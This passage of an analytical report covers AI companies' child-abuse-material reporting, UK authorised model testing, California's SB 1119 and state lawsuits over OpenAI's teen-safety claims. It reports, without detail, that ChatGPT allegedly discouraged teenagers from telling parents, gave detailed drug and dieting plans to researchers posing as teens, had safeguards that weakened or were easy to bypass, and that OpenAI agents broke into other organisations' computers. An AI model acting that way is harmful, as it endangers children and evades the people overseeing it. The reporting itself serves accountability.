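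xAI, whose assistant Grok had produced sexualised images of children, filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. At first the police could not act on more than 90% of them because they said too little about the user. After NCMEC complained to X Corp., xAI resubmitted its past reports with more information. By the time it answered the committee's questions in 2026, xAI had already filed another 127,000 that year. If resubmitted reports count as new ones, some of these totals include the same incident twice.

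OpenAI is not on NCMEC's list of companies that filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out adequate location information in more than half of them. The list includes xAI, Amazon's AI division and Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot. A company could leave this information out of 49% of its reports and stay off the list, so OpenAI's absence is only modestly to its credit. But the evidence comes from NCMEC, which receives the reports, rather than from OpenAI.

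Public pressure seems to have improved the reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* quotes an August 2026 letter in which NCMEC credits an inquiry by the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, with "more actionable" reports from all eight companies he questioned. However, NCMEC had already seen improvements from Amazon and xAI in the first months of the year, before the inquiry opened in April.

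Nobody can yet properly compare AI companies' records on child sexual abuse material. Google publishes its report counts but, as of December 2025, did not say how many involved AI. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC which companies were still not reporting after it had contacted them, and whose AI products appeared in other companies' reports. The second question is especially useful because the answer could identify a company that files few reports while missing many cases.

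OpenAI also wants lawmakers to act. Its policy blueprint aims to update the law on AI-generated and altered CSAM, improve companies' reports, and build safeguards into AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). OpenAI could publish the figures in the table above without a new law.

### Why developers cannot simply test

Developers can test most safeguards by trying to defeat them. But possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States, and OpenAI says this makes it illegal to test models with such material, "even simulated". A tester who asks a model for such an image will have created an illegal image if the safeguard fails.

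Developers can still check parts of the system, for example by adding the hash of a harmless picture to the match list to see whether the software catches it, but they cannot directly measure how often a determined user would succeed in generating CSAM. Amazon says it is "not aware of any instances" of its models generating CSAM, but this is weak evidence because the law prevents anyone from testing for it systematically.

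A general exemption from the prohibition would be dangerous because an image made for a test can leak or may resemble a real child, and an offender could claim to be a researcher. OpenAI has instead supported New York's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would give clear legal protection for responsible work to detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content.

### Britain's authorised testers

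The United Kingdom has chosen to let the government authorise particular testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported in November 2025 that the testers could include technology companies and child-safety charities, and that they would examine models before release. In that month's debate, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister said a company could, under rigorous conditions, use the defence to "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs".

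The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the relevant part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect on 29 June. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that provide a defence for people the minister has authorised. A laboratory that began testing relying on the Act alone would still risk prosecution.

Under the power, testers could investigate whether someone has built or adapted a tool to make illegal material, and they could test whether a tool is capable of making it. The second kind of test is the relevant one for general-purpose assistants, which nobody designed to make such material. The regulations can also set conditions, let the minister suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make breaches a criminal offence punishable by a fine.

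The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers for their users' misuse.

Authorised testing could provide the missing failure rate. If testers made 3,000 varied attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate for attempts like theirs would probably be below 1 in 1,000. That result would be far more informative than a company's statement that it knows of no failures. However, 100,000 similar attempts by real users could still produce up to 100 illegal images.

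Section 111 permits testing but does not require it, so a developer with a weak safeguard could decline to take part. A British defence would not protect an OpenAI employee in San Francisco from American law, so the company would probably have to let an authorised body in Britain run the tests and send back the failure rates without the images.

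## Adam's Law: California turns promises into duties

OpenAI can weaken most of its protections for teenagers by changing a setting or editing a web page. California's Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, will limit that freedom. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

### From a veto to a signature

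California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. It also gives extra protections to users the operator knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and his office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025) presents it as part of a wider package on online safety. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports criticism that companies could avoid the extra duties by claiming not to know which users are minors.

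Assembly Bill 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went much further. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on these products for minors. His concern was reasonable because a model that handles 99.9% of such conversations well is still foreseeably capable of failing in the others.

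OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed the industry for the veto in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. Altman announced plans for ChatGPT to offer erotica to adults less than 24 hours after the veto, as the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan pointed out in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

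OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. A coalition of child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to OpenAI's role in writing it. Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in it. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and lawmakers used the measure's framework as the starting point for SB 1119, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

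Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February, and the Senate passed it 39–0 in May. The Assembly then amended it on 17 and 28 August, as LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records. The successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026) show what changed:

- On 17 August, lawmakers added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. They dropped a plan for the attorney general to publish an annual report on audits.
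- On 28 August, they removed the general duty again, along with punitive damages and the automatic filing of full audit reports with the attorney general. They also narrowed families' right to sue.

The general duty was probably the greatest loss for families. A court could have used it to decide whether a chatbot as a whole was unreasonably dangerous, even if the company had followed every specific rule. Both houses approved the final version on 31 August.

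### OpenAI's part in the bill

OpenAI endorsed the bill on 28 August, the day of the second set of amendments. Its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), supports the requirements on age, risk assessment, independent audits, crisis support and advertising.

*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked on the bill with its three authors. An unnamed source described "moments of intense negotiation". OpenAI replied that its role was to explain how the latest models work and how they differ from social media. It also said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

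Altman also tried to speak to Newsom in the week before the final vote, according to a Politico story summarised in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week, and OpenAI would not comment on the record. Neither account shows which amendments, if any, OpenAI asked for.

The rules on memory are the best clue to OpenAI's influence. The June version would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours by default. The final law only turns off the use of past conversations in new ones, and it lets companies with effective safeguards leave that memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds. In its letter, OpenAI calls memory "integral" to a safe experience and praises lawmakers for trying to preserve it. However, the trade group TechNet had also objected to the deletion rule.

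### Does the law cover ChatGPT?

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The system must have a natural-language interface, give adaptive, human-like responses, and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video game characters and some other narrow tools.

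ChatGPT almost certainly qualifies as a companion chatbot, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it. ChatGPT remembers users and writes in a human-like way, and some teenagers already confide in it. The privacy committee's analysis names ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose models that can be companion chatbots. TechNet, which opposed parts of the bill, agreed that the definition includes general-purpose systems.

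The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) offers some support for a narrower reading, describing companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, friendship or romance. But those words are not in the definition, and OpenAI would find it awkward to argue for this reading after presenting ChatGPT for Teens to the governor as an example of the bill's principles in practice.

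Forlini is mostly right that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not admit minors. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, a company that excludes children is exempt from most of the duties. It must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and prosecutors can penalise it if it does not.

### When the duties begin

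| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Determining users' ages |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols, default limits, content rules, and limits on data and advertising |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's public complaint system and for each operator's first test of its safety features with children and parents |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audit of existing chatbots |
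| 1 January 2032 | Audits for operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue |

The first date is an inference, because lawmakers set no separate starting date for the age rule and California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they are passed.

The same convention creates a gap, because SB 1119 deletes SB 243's extra protections for known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal duties to remind minors to take breaks and to prevent sexually explicit images will lapse for six months before their replacements begin. SB 243's suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force throughout.

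### Age and risk assessment

An operator can meet the age rule by determining each user's age, mainly from a signal sent by the user's device, or by giving every user the protections for children without checking ages. Under a separate California law, parents who set up a phone or computer for a child will be able to have the device send apps the child's age bracket, without a name or a document.

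The device signal would help ChatGPT most with new users, because there is little data for predicting their ages. In July, lawmakers were still considering a bill to extend the signal to websites, which many students use instead of the app.

From July 2027, an operator must also complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment has to summarise the operator's evaluations of each "covered harm", a term with four parts:

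1. Physical or financial harm that the operator could reasonably have foreseen.
2. Severe emotional or psychological harm, if it was foreseeable and a reasonable child would also have suffered it.
3. A highly offensive invasion of privacy rights that state or federal law protects.
4. Unlawful discrimination.

The operator has to describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and justify relying on them alone if it ran no other tests. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models in August and September 2026. At that pace, it would need several assessments a year.

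This duty improves on voluntary system cards because OpenAI could no longer release a model without evaluating its risks to children. But the law sets no minimum score. Operators do not have to publish the assessment, and the public gets only a "high-level description" of the company's protections. A model that scored 63.5% on eating disorders, as GPT-5.5 Instant did, could still be lawful if the company had taken reasonable measures.

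### Defaults, content and data

Several of the new rules are stricter than ChatGPT's settings in autumn 2026, while others are looser.

| Subject | ChatGPT for Teens | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | On by default in most regions | Off by default, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 |
| One session | Suggests a break | One-hour limit |
| Daily use | No limit, but a parent can block set hours | Two-hour limit |
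| Training on chats | On by default | No explicit rule, but only necessary uses of personal data |
| Advertising | None | Allowed if labelled and not based on a profile of the child |

Operators must also turn off push notifications by default. Only a parent can change the time limits and other defaults, so they stay in place for a teenager without a linked account. Operators must let parents block all access for a child under 16.

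The time limits could do the most to reduce heavy use. Adam Raine allegedly spent four hours a day with ChatGPT. Under this law, his access would have ended after two. The limit covers all the chatbots one operator controls, but a teenager can switch to another company's.

OpenAI admitted in 2025 that safeguards can weaken over a long exchange. The memory exception for 16- and 17-year-olds addresses this problem by requiring operators that leave memory on to have effective guardrails against it. For example, an operator could stop the chatbot from recalling earlier conversations about self-harm.

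The content rules overlap heavily with OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. An operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from:

- encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, or the use of alcohol or narcotics
- trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a regulated medical device
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
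- using excessive praise or flattery
- helping a child hide their use or get around parental controls

One bad reply would not automatically break these rules. This standard is more realistic than New Mexico's order that Meta "prohibit and prevent" romantic conversations with minors, but a court would have to decide how many bad replies amount to a violation. ChatGPT probably did not claim to be capable of emotion when it told testers its favourite colour, but telling a teenager that it missed them would be harder to defend.

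The data rules may force OpenAI to change a setting that mainly benefits the company, the one that lets it train models on children's conversations. An operator may use a child's personal information only as necessary to provide or maintain the service the child asked for, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law. Training future models on a 14-year-old's conversations does not obviously fit any of these purposes. OpenAI could argue that training is necessary to maintain ChatGPT. Lawmakers left room for that argument by omitting the explicit ban on such training that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had requested.

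OpenAI's promise on advertising is stricter than the law. ChatGPT shows teenagers no ads, but from July 2027 OpenAI could legally show a 15-year-old ads based on age, approximate location and the products mentioned in the current session.

### Alerting a parent

Altman promised in September 2025 to try to contact the parents of suicidal teenagers, but OpenAI launched alerts only for parents with linked accounts. Lawmakers considered making these alerts mandatory. The June version of the bill required an operator to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk of a covered harm.

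The final law is much weaker. The duty arises only if the operator "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the accounts are linked and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988, the US crisis line, or an equivalent service

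An operator must tell a parent, where practicable, only if it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, so it can comply without ever alerting a parent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, overstates the duty by writing that operators will have to alert parents when they detect a threat.

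The table applies these rules to a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's.

| What happens | Breach? | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find an imminent threat, and OpenAI does nothing | Yes | Prosecutors, and the family if the child was harmed as a result |
| Reviewers find an imminent threat, and ChatGPT offers a direct connection to 988 but sends no alert | No | Nobody, under this rule |
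| OpenAI offers no crisis line and alerts the parent two days later | Probably | Prosecutors, and the family if the delay caused harm |
| The software misses the messages, so nobody assesses the threat | Probably not of this rule, but perhaps of the duty to refer children to a crisis service | Prosecutors, and the family if the missing referral caused harm |
| OpenAI learns that the child has died because of the conversations and tells no parent | Yes, if notice was practicable | Prosecutors only |

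The word "determines" gives operators an incentive to review fewer conversations, because they will then find fewer imminent threats. The duty to report child sexual abuse material has the same weakness. Lawmakers also did not specify whether a high score from a classifier counts as a determination or a person must confirm it. The answer could decide a case like Adam Raine's, in which OpenAI's software allegedly flagged hundreds of his messages.

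The law improves on OpenAI's promise in two ways. It allows for the possibility that the parent is the danger, which OpenAI's help page does not. It also protects teenagers without a linked account by requiring the operator, which cannot alert a parent, to offer a direct route to a crisis line.

A separate rule requires the crisis protocol to include a clear and timely referral to a crisis service for every child. Lawmakers set no pass rate for these referrals either. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of its replies to the Youth AI Safety Institute's prompts on suicide and self-harm. A prosecutor could present the other 23% as evidence of an inadequate protocol, and OpenAI could reply that having a protocol does not mean it works every time.

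### Independent audits

Each large operator must have an outside auditor examine its compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor gets access to the documents reasonably needed for the audit and reports on the operator's policies, its internal controls and any material failure to comply. The report must also describe the operator's measures against covered harms and the tests of whether those measures work.

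After the first audit, an operator must get another before releasing a modified chatbot if its own risk assessment shows that the risk to children has increased. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations than the model it replaced. If OpenAI recorded a similar decline in a future assessment, it would have to pay for an audit before launch. But OpenAI would write the assessment itself and could conclude that other improvements outweighed the decline.

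Lawmakers wrote two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill to create a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405, so the shorter version should apply. It omits the longer version's requirements that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury and that the report describe the audit's methodology. Without the methodology, a favourable result will be harder to judge.

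The public will see little of the results. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days of receiving the report. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause", but must keep it confidential except for enforcement. The operator can redact trade secrets first.

The attorney general does not have to publish anything about the audits in 2028 or later. On 17 August, lawmakers dropped a plan for an annual public report starting in 2028, though GovBuddy's introduction to the law still mentions it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) had predicted "major costs annually" for the report, which may explain why lawmakers dropped it. The attorney general must instead open a system for consumer complaints by 2028, but does not have to publish the complaints.

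### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to change its product.

These penalties increase with the number of children affected, so they are small for a failure that affects only one. If OpenAI negligently left memory on for 100,000 Californian 14-year-olds, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. The maximum for negligently ignoring an imminent threat to one child's life would be $5,000.

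A family's lawsuit matters most after an individual child has been seriously harmed. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, usage reminders, default settings, notices that the chatbot is AI, and content. They can recover their actual losses and legal fees. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000.

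Families cannot sue under this law over a failed age check, a missing risk assessment, misuse of data or a poor audit. If OpenAI mistook a 14-year-old for an adult, the family would have to argue that the company still owed the child the protections it failed to provide. That argument has a reasonable chance because the law requires those protections for a "child user", which it defines by actual age, not by what the company believed.

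The law adds to other legal duties. Families can still bring negligence and product liability claims like those in the Raine case, and SB 243 creates a separate right to sue, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. These other claims will be especially important after a death, because Adam's Law lets a parent sue on the child's behalf but does not mention the parent's own loss.

### Objections and replies

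A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the proposed audits burdensome and ineffective. It wanted the legislature, not the attorney general, to define the audits' purpose. TechNet added that audits expose confidential information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing.

Lawmakers answered the complaint about cost by requiring audits every two years instead of annually, keeping the reports confidential and exempting smaller firms until 2032. They did not fully answer the complaint about standards. The final law no longer asks the attorney general to write detailed audit rules, and the new registry covers the auditors rather than the standards they apply. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a 77% hotline rate was reasonable. This is a reason to set measurable standards rather than abandon audits, because internal testing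 has the same problem and is hidden from outsiders.

TechNet's objection to the time limits is stronger. It argued that limits suited to a companion product do not suit a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for school. A parent can raise the limit, but a student whose parents never link an account could be locked out partway through an essay. Limiting only personal conversation would address the danger more directly, but homework questions and personal disclosures often occur in the same chat, and the company would have to separate them.

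For adults, the main concern is privacy, because a company cannot identify children without checking everyone in some way. The device signal reduces this concern by sending an age bracket rather than an identity. However, lawmakers did not forbid more intrusive methods, and OpenAI may keep using selfies and documents for appeals. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, recommended applying the bill to users of all ages. That would remove most of the need for age checks, but adults would lose features such as memory unless they could opt out.

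Some children's groups thought the bill was too weak even before the August amendments. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted it to borrow from a New York bill based on AB 1064 and clearly prohibit simulated friendship and affection. The amendments then reduced what families can claim. Business groups had argued that overlapping lawsuits would be duplicative and open to abuse. That is a fair reason to prevent double recovery, but families should still be able to sue over age checks, because all the other protections depend on them.

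The law could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that an earlier ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague and invited censorship. Lawmakers replaced it with the rule on excessive praise, which is somewhat clearer. The privacy committee's staff argued that a chatbot has no speech rights of its own. They cited a Florida judge who had rejected a free speech defence by Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, but that case settled without an authoritative ruling.

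### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress had passed no comparable law when California acted. US senators proposed banning chatbots for minors in 2025, but O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, still described an "absence of federal action" at the end of August 2026. Congress could pre-empt Adam's Law by passing a federal statute that displaces state rules on the same subject. Forlini recounts that in 2025 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, backed the goal of a single national approach and wrote favourably of proposals for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 is a clear change of strategy, but it does not commit the company to defending the law in Congress. A federal law that imposed the same duties and required a public audit report would protect more children than California's can, while a moratorium with no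 federal replacement would make these duties voluntary again.

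## What OpenAI told regulators, and the lawsuits over its safety claims

OpenAI has made nearly all its promises about teenagers to the public, in blog posts, help pages and product launches. It could change these promises without asking anyone, because no government authority was a party to them. If OpenAI breaks a commitment it made to an authority, the authority may be able to take it to court. OpenAI made few such commitments in 2025, and the most binding ones hardly mention children.

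Between June and November 2026, at least 11 states sued OpenAI, arguing that its public statements about safety had deceived consumers.

### Letters and orders in 2025

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a letter from 44 attorneys general to a dozen AI companies, including OpenAI, about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. The main example in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) is Meta's internal rules, not anything OpenAI had done.

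The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI alone on 5 September. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure its business and either of them could have challenged the plan. They cited the death of a young Californian who had talked at length with ChatGPT, and asked what precautions OpenAI took and how it governed safety.

Six days later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies test for harm, enforce their age limits, use personal data and make money from engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* treats the inquiry as a sign that federal enforcement may follow.

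In December, Bird joined a second letter, announced in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), 42 attorneys general signed it, seeking safeguards against sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and delusional replies.

| Date | Who asked, and for what | What OpenAI had to do | Minors mentioned? | Enforceable? |
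|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general: an end to sexual conversations with children | Nothing it was not already bound to do | Yes, they are the main subject | No |
| 5 September 2025 | California and Delaware: information on safety and governance | Satisfy both offices before restructuring | Yes | Only through the review of the restructuring |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC: reports on how chatbots affect children | Answer the questions | Yes, they are the main subject | Yes, but only the duty to answer |
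| 28 October 2025 | California and Delaware: conditions for the restructuring | Keep to the conditions | In general terms, in California's version | Yes, by the attorneys general |
| 10 December 2025 | 42 attorneys general: safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies | Nothing it was not already bound to do | Yes, among vulnerable users | No |

The two multistate letters were mainly warnings. The attorneys general who signed them could not order OpenAI to do anything, but they could sue under existing laws, and Bird did so ten months after the second letter. The FTC orders are stronger because a company cannot lawfully ignore them or answer falsely. OpenAI's answers may contain the detection rates it has not published, but the FTC has to protect confidential business information. An honest answer that describes a weak safeguard would also fully comply with the orders.

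### The conditions for OpenAI's restructuring

After OpenAI accepted their conditions, California and Delaware agreed on 28 October 2025 not to oppose the company's restructuring. OpenAI's non-profit foundation keeps control of the new for-profit company. On questions of safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. California's memorandum also commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers and others, but it sets no measure of success.

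The condition on directors is firmer than OpenAI's public promise to put teen safety ahead of "other goals", because it specifies which interest comes second and a public official can enforce it. However, it governs who decides and on what grounds, not how ChatGPT treats teenagers. For example, the committee could have delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations than its predecessor, but it was not required to, because no condition sets a failure rate that would block a model.

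Parents cannot enforce these conditions themselves. They would have to persuade one of the two attorneys general to act.

### The eight suits of October 2026

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies in the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. Florida followed in June with the first state suit against OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under their consumer protection laws. The eight states also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the health of the community, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

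The eight states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general joined the comparable action against Meta in 2023.

The states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe without good grounds. They cite its statements to parents, its non-profit origins, a pledge on safety research that they say it did not fulfil, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. The age ratings are the most relevant to families, because a parent who sees "12+" in an app store may well think the app suits a 12-year-old, although OpenAI's own terms exclude anyone under 13.

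Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If ChatGPT discouraged teenagers from telling others about something unsafe after December 2025, that would conflict with OpenAI's written rule on secrecy. The states also cite incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, but these have little to do with child safety.

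### What Arkansas and Florida allege and want

In its complaint, one of the eight, Arkansas alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that it had encouraged suicide and self-harm, fed delusions and given bad medical advice (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The state also alleges that OpenAI breaches a separate state privacy law by collecting children's data without proper age checks and keeping it too long.

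Florida's earlier suit, which names Altman as a defendant, makes similar arguments. In Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers quote OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and call it false. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely implying that it tests its models adequately, and of hiding from parents the risks of self-harm, addiction and cognitive decline. The state estimates that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT.

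| | Florida, June 2026 | Arkansas, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about minors | ChatGPT is not safe for teenagers, and OpenAI collects data from under-13s without a parent's consent | OpenAI sold ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers despite known risks, and mishandles children's data |
| Money | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and damages | $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 if it hurt an older or disabled person, repayments to users, and damages |
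| Orders on children or safety claims | Notice to parents and verifiable consent before collecting data from under-13s; an end to misleading safety claims | Main orders concern advanced models |
| Orders on advanced models | In September, asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development during the case | No testing of the most advanced models until outside monitors confirm the safeguards; no self-improving models until OpenAI shows they will follow human values |

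The size of any penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each misleading statement counts once, ten statements would cost OpenAI at most $100,000 under Florida's limit. If each statement counts once for every household it misled, one statement that misled 100,000 households could cost up to $1 billion.

Florida's order on data would require OpenAI to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13. The state's order on safety claims might change very little, because OpenAI could comply by deleting a few sentences and adding a warning, without changing how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal 15-year-old.

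Some of Florida's evidence is also weaker than its lawyers suggest. To show that ChatGPT is addictive, they cite a Drexel University study of teenagers' Reddit posts, but the study was about companion chatbots. They also cite an MIT study that found the heaviest ChatGPT users were lonelier, but this may be because lonely people use it more. They write that ChatGPT has "no ability to inform parents" about minors' conversations, but acknowledge two paragraphs later that it can alert parents with linked accounts.

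The state's best evidence comes from tests of ChatGPT. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning before providing detailed plans for drug use or extreme dieting. They published the results in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls or age prediction.

### OpenAI's reply and the suits of November

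In a public statement responding to the eight states, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said that no system can be perfect and that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

That reply is partly fair, since some competitors do less for teenagers. But it does not directly address the main charge that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading. "Industry-leading" is also a new safety claim that OpenAI would struggle to prove, because its main competitors publish no comparable scores for users under 18.

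A better defence is that, as Fortune points out, all of the eight states' allegations may concern events before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The states respond that the current version may be no less dangerous. Later improvements would not make an earlier false statement true, so OpenAI could still owe penalties for it, but they would weaken the case for ordering further changes to the product.

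Oregon's suit, filed on 17 November, does challenge the newer product. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state calls the product's safeguards easy to bypass and says it did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Oregon also alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm a parent's permission. The state is seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion.

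If Oregon bases its claim about alerts on the Youth AI Safety Institute's October test, OpenAI will probably repeat its objection about how long the accounts had been linked. A court could settle that dispute by ordering OpenAI to produce its logs.

California sued at almost the same time. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. California's attorney general had accepted OpenAI's safety conditions 13 months earlier. He and Oregon's attorney general are Democrats, so the complaint that OpenAI misled the public no longer comes almost entirely from Republicans.

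### When a safety claim is deceptive

The states do not need a special chatbot law to bring these cases. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* states, "No law has an AI exemption." Consumer law has long applied to misleading claims about cars, medicines and toys.

Under Florida law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that leaves them worse off. It must also be material, meaning that it concerns something that matters to the consumer's decision. Florida argues that safety influences whether people use ChatGPT, which is probably the easiest part of its case to prove.

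A deception claim avoids some of the difficulty of the Raine case, in which Adam's parents have to show that ChatGPT helped cause his death. A state can in principle win a penalty by showing that an advertisement was likely to mislead parents, even if no child was hurt. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in his state had led to the suit. He would still need evidence of actual losses to justify compensation.

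Florida has also accused OpenAI of fraudulent misrepresentation, which is harder to prove. For that claim, the state alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's statements and that the company knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers.

If OpenAI sincerely planned to contact the authorities in emergencies and later found that it could not, its promise to do so may not have been deceptive. The state would have a stronger deception case if OpenAI had no such plan when it made the promise, or kept repeating the promise after abandoning the plan. An undertaking to an authority gives more protection because OpenAI has to keep it, whatever it originally intended.

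### Testing one sentence

OpenAI claimed in its marketing that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." The table shows what a parent might reasonably take this to mean, and whether that was true when Florida sued in June 2026.

| Possible meaning | Was it true in June 2026? |
|---|---|
| Some protections switch on without a parent doing anything | Yes, for accounts OpenAI recognised as belonging to teenagers |
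| Every teenager using ChatGPT gets those protections | No. A teenager could give a false birth date or use ChatGPT without signing in |
| A parent will hear if their child is in danger | No, unless the accounts were linked, and not always then |
| ChatGPT seldom gives teenagers harmful replies | Unknown, because OpenAI had published no rate for ordinary use |

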